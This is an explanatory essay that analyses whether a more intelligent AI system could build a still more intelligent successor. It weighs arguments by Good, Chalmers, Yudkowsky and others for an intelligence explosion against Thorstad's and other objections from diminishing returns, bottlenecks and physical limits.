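# Whether a system twice as intelligent as another could turn itself into a still more intelligent successor

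## What the claim says and what a proof of it would have to show

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. The idea goes back to the 1960s and rests on a repeated step in which a system produces a more intelligent system, which then does the same. One informal version of this step claims that a system twice as intelligent as another can turn itself into something more intelligent still, given a rich environment with data, tools, computers and problems to work on. Nobody has proved this claim.

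The statistician I. J. Good gave the wider argument its best-known form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes dated 1966), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good only implies in that passage that the process would repeat. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the repetition explicitly. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research along with everything else.

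A successor here is the system that results when a system modifies itself or builds a replacement. Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, tools, training or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), whether or not the change helps. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of some computer viruses, which rewrite their own code to evade detection software. Doing so makes them no better at anything else.

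Recursive self-improvement is a narrower process in which each improvement adds to the capacity to make the next one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007. Yampolskiy would count a system that engineered a faster type of memory, but not one that only acquired more memory of the kind it already has, because that system runs better without being any better at improving itself.

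### The schema

Let S and T be systems and let E be an environment. Let m be an intelligence measure, meaning a rule that assigns each system a number for how well it achieves goals. The claim then reads:

The claim is that if one system scores twice as high as another on a given measure of intelligence, then the higher-scoring system, acting in a given environment, produces a successor that scores higher still, and that successor can do the same.

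The condition compares T with S, but T makes no use of S in building its successor. Nearly any system is twice as intelligent as something, so the condition excludes almost nothing. Suppose that a thermostat scores 1 and that a better thermostat, which also learns when the house is empty, scores 2. The schema as it stands implies that the better thermostat could build a third, still more intelligent one. It could not, because it has no ability to design anything, despite being twice as intelligent as the first.

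One repair is to add that S could build T. Then at least one of the systems can design others, and if T can do whatever S can do, T could build another T. But another T is only T's equal. Hall (2007) argues in *Self-improving AI* that if humans can build an AI that matches them, the AI could build one that matches it, but that it does not follow that either can improve without limit. For T to build something better than itself, its extra intelligence has to include extra skill at design, and its doubled score may come from translation or chess instead. David Chalmers's proportionality thesis fills this gap by assuming that design capacity rises at least in proportion to intelligence.

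The other way to repair the claim is to replace the ratio with a threshold. Hall observes that chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. He supposes that there is a level of learning ability, which he calls universality, above which a program can improve itself indefinitely, and he suspects that the average human mind may fall just short of it. He suggests that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might begin runaway self-improvement. This is speculation, and Hall has no measurements to support the numbers. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, John von Neumann similarly describes a critical size below which machines build worse machines and above which the process can become explosive. If there is such a threshold, whether a system can keep improving itself depends on whether it is above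 the threshold, not on how much more intelligent it is than another system. A system just above the threshold might be only 1% more intelligent than one just below it, while a system twice as intelligent as another could still be far below it.

Good assumes that people build his machine, and he defines it as better than people at designing machines. This is a much stronger premise than one system being twice as intelligent as another, which doesn't specify who built the system or how well it designs machines. The weaker premise needs a further argument to support his conclusion.

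### The system and its environment

The environment is everything outside the system that it acts on and receives observations or rewards from. The system receives an observation and chooses an action, the action changes the environment, and the loop repeats with a new observation and perhaps a reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes present-day AI agents in this way. Their observations are files, tool outputs and other feedback, their actions are messages, tool calls and runs of code, and the loop continues until some stopping condition is met. A language model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent in the paper's sense.

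Self-modification fits this description a little awkwardly, but a program that rewrites itself typically edits a copy of its own source code and then starts the edited version. During the edit, the copy is part of the environment, like any other file. Once it runs, it is the system. So a successor usually begins outside the system that makes it, and it makes little difference whether T "modifies itself" or "builds a replacement". Ord counts both as recursive self-improvement.

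The meaning of the claim depends a good deal on what counts as part of the system. T might be a single program, with everything else treated as its environment. Or T might be a research process that produces the next AI system, in which AI systems write code and run experiments while people choose the problems and check the results. Yampolskiy calls recursive self-improvement "direct" only when the system makes every modification itself, and "indirect" when people and software make them together. Usage has since broadened. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, found that people used the term for everything from any feedback at all between AI and AI research to fully autonomous growth, and decided not to use it in a technical sense.

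The evidence needed depends on whether T is an AI company, with its staff and data centres, or the model alone. If T is the company, it plainly produces more capable successors, because AI companies release them every few months. If T is the model alone, the evidence is weaker. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. Chen and colleagues cite this figure along with the company's view that choosing research directions remained the bottleneck. The figure shows that the model does much of the coding, which is far less than producing its own successor. A model twice as intelligent also wouldn't make the whole process twice as intelligent, since the people and the computers would stay the same.

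Matt Mahoney, a programmer, took the strictest reading in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a message he sent on 15 June 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity. Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement, meaning a simulated environment in which agents raise their own intelligence or some suitable stand-in for it. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and an external fitness function picks the survivors, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. In a second message five days later, Mahoney (2008) added that the parent must have "sole authority to make fitness decisions for its children". He argued that if real recursive self-improvement is possible, a toy version with agents far less intelligent than people should be possible too. Without one, he saw little reason to believe that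 humanity was close to the real thing.

By September he had written what he called a "rather trivial" program of this kind himself. He then conceded in a message that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal (quoted in Denis, 2008, *A model of RSI*).

Mahoney's rules are stricter than the schema. A rich environment supplies outside information and outside tests, and he forbade both. A system could therefore break his rules and still support the claim. Most current work breaks them. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 that Chen and colleagues surveyed concern systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator.

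### Five conditions

To prove the claim, and to get an explosion out of it, someone would have to establish the following:

1. The measure m means something: its numbers track how well systems achieve goals, so that "more" and "twice" have a sense.
2. A better system exists, and could run on the hardware that E contains.
3. T can find such a system with the information and computing power available to it, in a reasonable time.
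4. T can recognise the better system as better.
5. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.

A system can produce a more intelligent successor if intelligence can be measured, such a successor is possible, and the system can find it and recognize it as better. For the improvement to continue, the same conditions must hold for the successor, which may face a harder version of each problem. Small programs that rewrite themselves are enough to show how each condition can fail.

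Whether each machine counts as more intelligent than its parent depends on the measure m. In the same SL4 thread, Peter de Blanc described a machine, which McCabe (2008) quotes in a reply, that outputs a copy of itself with the model number in its memory increased by one. De Blanc was making a point about complexity, but suppose that m just reads off the model number. Then every machine beats its parent and the process never stalls, although the thousandth machine can do nothing useful that the first could not. Real software raises a subtler difficulty because a general-purpose program may improve in one area and get worse in another, as Yampolskiy notes. Without a rule for weighing the areas against each other, nobody can say whether the new version is an improvement.

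There may also be no better system to build. Mahoney imagined an agent that repeatedly makes a randomly modified copy of itself and plays chess against it, with the loser deleted. After many rounds the survivor plays very well. But the agents may eventually solve chess completely, perhaps by proving that perfect play always ends in a draw, and then no stronger player is possible. Richer tasks may have a much higher limit on performance, or none. No general rule prevents a machine from building something more capable than itself. Von Neumann's mid-century design for a self-reproducing machine, whose history *From Idea to Reality* recounts, allowed for offspring that perform more complex tasks than their parents. But the machine in that design works from an encoded description on a tape, which somebody has to devise.

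*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) models this search problem simply enough to check by hand. The model has a finite set of programs, each with a score, and lower scores are better. Each program, when run, outputs a program from the set according to fixed probabilities. If the new program has a better score than the current one, it replaces it; otherwise the current one runs again. Wang's example has four programs, ranked from p1, the best, to p4, the worst.

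| Current program | Chance of output p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Average steps to reach p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| p2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 |
| p3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| p4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.06 |

In one possible run, the process starts at p3, which outputs p4. p4 has a worse score, so p3 stays. It then outputs p2, which replaces it and outputs p1, and the process ends there. If a single row is changed so that p4 only ever outputs itself, the best program still exists and still has the best score, but a process that starts at p4 stays there forever. Trying every possible program up to some length would avoid this, but would take an amount of computing time that Yampolskiy considers unfeasible in practice.

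Wang's model gives the system a score for each program, so it can recognize a better successor. In simulations with up to 2^20 programs, about a million, he found that the average number of steps to the best program grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added a roughly constant number of steps. That count leaves out the work of computing the scores, which Wang did in advance and which he acknowledges took longer than trying every program would have. The score is a verifier, which here means anything a system can use to judge whether a candidate successor is better, such as a proof, a test set or the result of a game. Without it, p3 in the run above would have handed over to p4, the worst of the four. Language models that train on their own output face a similar problem. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction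 Estimators* (2026) points out that if a successor is trained only to reproduce what its predecessor generates, perfect training gives back the predecessor.

Finally, the gains can run out. An optimising compiler makes source code more efficient, and a programmer can run one on its own source code. Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might yield a 20% improvement and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the compiler reaches a version that it cannot improve. With these illustrative figures, the first two passes yield about 24% in total, and later passes add almost nothing.

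Even if every system can build a more intelligent successor, the gains may shrink so quickly that intelligence never passes a fixed limit. Suppose that T scores 100 and that successive rounds add 10, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the one before. Every successor is more intelligent than its parent, so the schema's inequality holds at every step, but no successor ever reaches 120. A proof of an explosion would therefore also have to show that the gains don't shrink this way. A minimum gain per round would be enough, because if every round added at least 10, the scores would eventually pass any given level.

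## The case that a more intelligent system can build a better successor

The best argument for the claim assumes that S designed T and that T is better than S at designing intelligent systems. Since S designed T, T is at most as intelligent as the best system S can design. T is the better designer, so it can design something more intelligent than that system, and therefore more intelligent than itself.

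Suppose S can design systems that score up to 150 on a measure of intelligence, and it builds T to score 150. If T can design systems that score up to 160, it can build a successor that scores 10 points higher than itself. Chalmers (2010) spells out this reasoning in *The Singularity* and finds it in Good's few sentences on the ultraintelligent machine. T doesn't have to be twice as intelligent as S, only better at designing systems, so the argument doesn't apply to a thermostat, which can't design anything.

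In practice S is usually a large team that works for years, with computers, earlier research and one another's help, and T has to out-design the whole team. A machine more intelligent than any single member might still fail to do that, especially if it works alone or has only a week. Good's original argument has this problem too, because he compares his machine with one man at a time.

### From one machine to the next

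Chalmers makes the design step part of a longer argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. Each premise applies "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build such machines prevents that step.

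Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, gave the argument from evolution a secondary role. One reason was that intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and only planets where it has evolved have anyone to observe it.

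The second premise rests on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Having children isn't obviously extendible. Neither is simulating brains, because copying a brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. Programming and machine learning probably are extendible. If machine learning produces the first AI, its makers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. This premise requires only one modest improvement, which is much less than the third requires.

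The third premise contains the repeated step. Write G(x) for the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) for the intelligence of the best system that x can create. Chalmers assumes that people can create something more intelligent than themselves. He also assumes the proportionality thesis, which in its formal version says that if one system is more intelligent than another by some ratio, its capacity to create intelligent systems is greater by at least that ratio. Let AI₀ be the people, let AI₁ be the machine they create, and let δ be the ratio of its intelligence to theirs. Then:

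G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀) ≥ δ × G(AI₁)

The first inequality is the proportionality thesis. The second holds because people created AI₁, so the best system they can create is at least as intelligent as AI₁. Therefore, AI₁ can create a machine δ times as intelligent as itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to every one after it.

The claim about doubling is a special case. If S replaces the people, T replaces AI₁ and δ is 2, then T can build a successor twice as intelligent as itself. Seven doublings multiply intelligence by more than 100. With a δ of 1.1, or a 10% increase per generation, the same growth takes 49 generations. The claim follows by simple algebra if S can build T and the proportionality thesis holds, so it depends almost entirely on the thesis.

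Chalmers tries to assume as little as possible in claiming that a more intelligent system can build a better successor. The claim only has to hold for some type of system that people can build and that can build more of its own type. It doesn't have to hold forever, and he suggests that 100 generations might be enough. The ability that increases with each generation doesn't have to be intelligence either. It could be programming ability, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. Other abilities would then increase too, to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

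### Steady and shrinking gains

Chalmers accepts that the thesis may fail if gains shrink, for example from 10% in one generation to 5% in the next and then 2.5%. The table compares these shrinking gains with a steady 10% gain per generation and with a series that starts with a doubling. Each row starts from an intelligence of 1.

| Gain in each generation | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
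|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.61 | 2.59 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | about 1.21 |
| 100%, 50%, 25%, ... | 2.00 | 3.75 | 4.48 | 4.76 | about 4.77 |

In the bottom row, the first machine is twice as intelligent as its maker and every later machine improves on the one before, so the informal claim is true of all of them. But none reaches five times the starting level, whereas Chalmers's example of a threshold for superintelligence is 100 times the human level.

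Shrinking gains lead to a ceiling only if they add up to a finite total. Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each half the last, add up to 20%. But if the gains are 10%, then a half of 10%, then a third of 10%, then a quarter, their sum has no limit. The machines would eventually pass any given level of intelligence, although they would need more than 600 generations to double the intelligence they started with.

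The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes such a series, because he counts a machine as the next generation only if it exceeds its maker's intelligence by at least a fixed amount. This reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show that each machine can build one that much more intelligent than itself. That claim is the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers accepts an opponent can still question.

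Chalmers's positive case for the thesis is fairly brief. He expects a 10% increase in the relevant abilities to bring intellectual breakthroughs, so that the next gain would be well above 10%. He thinks Alan Turing and an average person differed relatively little in their ability as designers, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This suggests that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. But the computer was far less intelligent than Turing, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether designers can build something more intelligent than themselves.

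A system that improves in small steps might also get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers thinks this is less likely because minds can differ in so many ways and there are so many routes from one design to the next. A designer can also skip the small steps and go straight to a promising design that is quite different from the current one.

If gains in intelligence run out, Chalmers falls back on speed. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would be far beyond people even if its algorithms were no better than theirs. But his original argument stipulates that extra speed doesn't count as extra intelligence, so speed could produce many of the effects of an intelligence explosion without making the claim about more intelligent successors true.

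In 2010 Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, though he thought an intelligence explosion was more likely to fail for lack of motivation, in people or in the machines. In 2012 he wrote that he had no "knockdown argument" that AI++ is possible, and that the success of his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the range of possible intelligent systems. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked it directly. What counts as "proportionate" also depends on the scale of measurement, because changing the scale can turn steady gains into shrinking ones.

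Chalmers parodied Good's argument by applying it to teaching. He defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better than the colleague's pupils, and the limits of the brain would probably make the gains shrink. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different. The most obvious difference is that a designer can change the machine, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

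### A minimum level for machines that build machines

Another objection is that machines can only build things simpler than themselves. Everyday experience seems to support this, since a factory is more complicated than the goods it makes. In the 1940s, von Neumann set out to explain how complicated machines could come from simpler ones. His paper *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948) describes a machine that is no more complicated than what it builds.

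The machine floats in a reservoir of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. Its unit A builds whatever machine a set of instructions describes, and its unit B copies instructions. Unit C controls the other two. It has A build the new machine and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. The three units together form D. If D holds instructions that describe D, it builds another D and gives it the same instructions. This is not circular, because D exists before anyone adds the description of it.

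The instructions can also include a description of another machine, F. The parent then builds both a copy of itself and F. If a random change alters the description of F, the offspring can still reproduce, but they build something different from F. Von Neumann compared this to a mutation that doesn't kill the organism. He concluded that complication is "probably degenerative" at low levels, where a machine can only build simpler machines, but that above "a certain minimum level" machines can reproduce themselves or build more complex ones. This minimum level is the same idea as the critical size in the passage that Yampolskiy quotes.

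According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann considered reproduction alone trivial, since crystals reproduce without growing more complex. He wanted to explain the growth in complexity.

The design answers the objection that no machine can build anything more complex than itself, but it is much weaker support for the claim about intelligence. The machine still depends on somebody else for its instructions, and Von Neumann says that a larger and more complex product needs a larger set of instructions. For the claim to be true, T would have to write those instructions itself.

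### How much one improvement buys

Yudkowsky (2013), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adopts Chalmers's thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and turns it into a quantitative question. A system can use its intelligence to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers, which make it more intelligent. Yudkowsky calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and asks whether the returns are large enough to keep the process going.

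He illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In the first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

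The reaction grew that slowly because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that come out late. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

For a self-improving system, k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to. If gains of 10 points lead to gains of 5 and then 2.5, k is one half. Yudkowsky describes what might happen at different values:

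- With k below 1, the process fizzles. Suppose that a system's gain is only the logarithm of the effort it spends. An effort of 1,000,000 yields a gain of 6, and adding that 6 to the effort raises the gain to just 6.0000026.
- With k slightly above 1, AI systems grow together with the rest of the economy, which speeds up gradually. No single system pulls far ahead.
- With k well above 1 and short rounds, one system improves its own software, rents more computers and leaves people far behind before anyone has built a new chip factory.

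He defends the third possibility with evidence from hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, and offers the comparison with uranium only as a simple example. If each increase in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically. By his figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from Australopithecus, an early hominid, to Homo erectus, and only about 1.8 million more to get to modern humans.

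Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, the species would evolve a smaller brain and save the energy. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better-organised brains made bigger ones worth having, and he takes this as a sign that the returns on extra thinking hadn't fallen sharply.

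He then applies this to a system that improves itself. Natural selection improves brains from outside, and it doesn't get better at this as the brains become more intelligent. A self-improving system makes its own improvements. He argues that if natural selection could make steady progress, a process that gets better at making improvements should accelerate.

The fossils are evidence about how much work it took to get from one level of intelligence to the next, and they count against the view that every step needs exponentially more work. The main weakness of the inference is that Homo erectus didn't design Homo sapiens, so the fossils can't show whether a more intelligent system is proportionately better at that work. They also stop at the human level, while Good's argument is about machines above it.

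Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection probably came to favour brains more strongly over time, so steady progress could hide falling returns. He also acknowledges that cleverer hominids may have won far more mates than their small advantage in problem-solving would explain. He replies that returns can't have fallen very far, because evolution rarely preserves tiny advantages. Even a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, this would take about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. This is a fair reply to the idea that returns had almost vanished, but returns could still have declined moderately, which can be enough to produce a ceiling.

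Yudkowsky also addresses the problem that S is a whole team. Human researchers sleep, spend years in school and mostly share ideas by talking, and each has to learn what the others already know. An AI could work all day and copy what it has learned. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as human civilisation effectively applies to the relevant problems. If he is right, T could compete with the whole team. But nobody has measured that effective power, and his estimate rests on a list of human inefficiencies.

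### What might hold the process up

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) argues that the only prerequisite for an intelligence explosion is a machine intelligent enough to understand its own design. The machine must be able to think "analytically and imaginatively" about improving intelligent systems, not just read its own code, and be capable of doing a job in an AI laboratory. A machine only bright enough to do housework wouldn't start an explosion, because AI research would still go at the speed of human thought.

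This is a much better condition on T than a doubled score, since it concerns the ability that T would use. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a machine that can improve the design of intelligent systems can, more or less by definition, build a better successor. This leaves open how far the improvements go. Loosemore and Goertzel set the target at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, measured loosely by the rate of discovery, and would count even a rise that took a century. Gains that shrank toward a limit would still meet their target if the limit were high enough.

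Most of the essay answers a list of possible bottlenecks drawn up by the futurist Anders Sandberg. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that lack of money wouldn't be one, because governments and companies would compete to fund such a machine. Hardware might slow the start. If the first machine needed a supercomputer, its makers could perhaps produce hundreds of copies but not a million. With cheaper hardware they could copy one expert machine as often as they liked, whereas people have to train every human expert from scratch. Loosemore and Goertzel also argue that communication delays wouldn't matter much at first, because research divides into separate problems and electronic signals could be a thousand times faster than those in the brain.

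Experiments are a harder case, since some take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that companies complain about a shortage of researchers, not about how long experiments take. They say it would be an odd coincidence if science had reached the limits of its talent and the speed of its experiments at the same time. This is a reasonable argument that more talent would help now, but it doesn't show that experiments would keep up with a thousandfold increase in talent. The more thinking the machines do, the more likely they are to end up waiting for results.

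The software might also be too complex for the machine to improve, in which case Loosemore and Goertzel say it could build faster hardware instead. But they acknowledge that the machine would need a laboratory for this, and that some of its experiments might be slow. Their answer to the software bottleneck therefore depends on overcoming the experimental one. A machine that runs the same software a thousand times faster is also more intelligent by their standard, but not by Chalmers's.

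## The case that self-improvement stalls

A sceptic can deny that the more intelligent system could build a better successor at all, or can accept one improvement and deny that it would repeat. A milder sceptic accepts repeated improvement but expects it to be slow. These positions need different evidence, and a good argument that self-improvement would be slow may not show that it is impossible.

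In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against a stronger claim than the schema. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that defenders of the hypothesis have supplied very little. He doesn't say that such growth is physically impossible.

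Even steady exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, where the balance grows exponentially but never makes the owner suddenly rich.

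Fast growth also tends not to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known 1960 model it would have reached infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites projections that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason not to extend a growth curve indefinitely, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence will level off at any particular point. It also doesn't count against a system producing one better successor, or even ten over a century.

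### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer.

The best-known evidence comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad gives the period as 1971 to 2014, which is 21 or 22 doublings at one every two years, so each doubling took on average about 14% more researchers than the one before.

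He adds examples from medicine and farming. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but crop yields per acre grew 15% more slowly.

Human research slows down partly because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. AI systems that do research might avoid this part of the problem, because a machine can store and copy knowledge much more easily. Thorstad accepts this but thinks the main cause is that researchers of any kind, human or machine, tend to make the easy discoveries first.

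Suppose, based on the chip figures, that each doubling of T's intelligence takes 14% more research than the last. If a doubling also makes T 20% more productive as a researcher, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the one before, so progress speeds up. If it makes T only 10% more productive, each doubling takes about 4% more time, so progress slows but never stops. Harder ideas therefore don't prevent a better successor or, by themselves, set a ceiling on intelligence. An explosion depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of research, a condition that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds into a growth model.

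Thorstad acknowledges that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He thinks it becomes a severe threat over many orders of magnitude, because even a small decline per cycle adds up.

Economists also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms now get more patents for each unit of research input, but that their growth has declined once patents are taken into account. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the slowdown to markets, in which good inventions now have more trouble reaching customers. If that is the real obstacle, it matters less to T, which can use an improvement to its own software without selling it. But a count of patents doesn't show how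 large each advance is, and the chip figures measure a technical result that doesn't depend on sales.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A single part that can't be sped up can also limit how fast a whole process runs. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If an algorithm's designers can speed up nine-tenths of its work but not the rest, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Speeding up that nine-tenths tenfold makes the algorithm 5.3 times as fast, and speeding it up a thousandfold makes the algorithm 9.9 times as fast.

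Hardware could be the bottleneck for T. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and T is unlikely to make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. Thorstad also suggests that software may have little room left for improvement, since people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time. But long effort on a problem is only weak evidence that the best solution is near.

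A bottleneck of this kind delays T's better successor but doesn't prevent it. The problem is more serious if research needs both thinking and computing power, so that more of one achieves little without more of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that in this case self-improvement would fizzle out when computing power ran short, however much thinking the machines did.

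Physical limits could stop self-improvement. Thorstad's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Denser chips need more energy and can overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best chips are about ten times as wide as an atom. Doubling the density of a flat chip makes each transistor about 30% narrower, so fewer than seven more doublings would make it one atom wide.

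This is a strong argument against endless improvement by one method. T could still use more chips, or run better programs on the chips it has. Those methods must have physical limits too, but Thorstad doesn't estimate them, and a machine could be far more intelligent than any person by the time it reached them.

### Intelligence that lags behind its inputs

Even if T keeps getting more hardware, its intelligence may not rise in proportion. In 1972 the best chips had 3,500 transistors, and in 2022 they had 114 billion, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad argues that if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years. He expects many readers to find this implausible. He says anyone who believes it has to define intelligence in a way that makes it true, and then explain why intelligence in that sense would bring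 a proportionate ability to design intelligent systems.

Fifty years of chip-making increased the number of transistors about 33 million times, or about 25 doublings. If each doubling adds one point of intelligence instead of multiplying it, those fifty years took computers from 0 to 25 points. Getting from 25 to 50 would take another 25 doublings, or another 33-millionfold increase, and getting from 50 to 100 would take 50 doublings more. On these assumptions, intelligence could grow exponentially only if hardware grew much faster than exponentially.

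Thorstad supports this pattern with a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. But the result depends partly on the measure of performance. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

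The transistor example is good evidence against the idea that doubling T's hardware would double its intelligence, but much weaker evidence about self-modification. People designed each generation of chips, using software that ran on earlier ones, and transistor counts leave out improvements in the programs. If T found a better learning algorithm and ran it on the same chip, it would become more intelligent with the same 114 billion transistors.

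Nick Bostrom drew nearly the opposite lesson from Moore's law in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put in a constant amount of effort. Each doubling then adds more capacity than the last for the same effort, so a more capable system is easier to improve. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because Bloom and his co-authors found that it rose eighteenfold, and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence. Bostrom's premise needs both assumptions, so these objections are a serious problem for his argument.

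Thorstad comes closest to denying the first step when he discusses Chalmers's proportionality thesis and the comparison of Turing with an average person. He objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. T could be like them. He adds that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, can't show that the thesis would hold over a long series of improvements.

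### Replies to Thorstad

Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author answered Thorstad and other critics in a 2025 paper, *Rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than the strong version and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when fast growth would occur.

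Thorstad objects to falling back on a weak version of the hypothesis, which drops both accelerating growth and machines far beyond human level. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast episode recorded in October 2025, he called it "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion. He is right that an argument for modest growth doesn't support an explosion. But the claim that T can build a better successor, which can do the same, doesn't include acceleration either, so much of his critique doesn't apply to it. According to the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but rapid self-improvement could still change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety.

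In an online discussion of Davidson's paper, one commenter argued that copies of an AI researcher are worth less than extra human researchers because the copies would share the same ideas and blind spots. The commenter called a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer a "groupthink factory". Davidson's co-author replied that copies could retrain and work on different problems. Every copy is also as good as the original, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones. Both effects seem real, and the argument for a fast explosion depends on the copies' consistent quality making up for most of what is lost to their shared blind spots.

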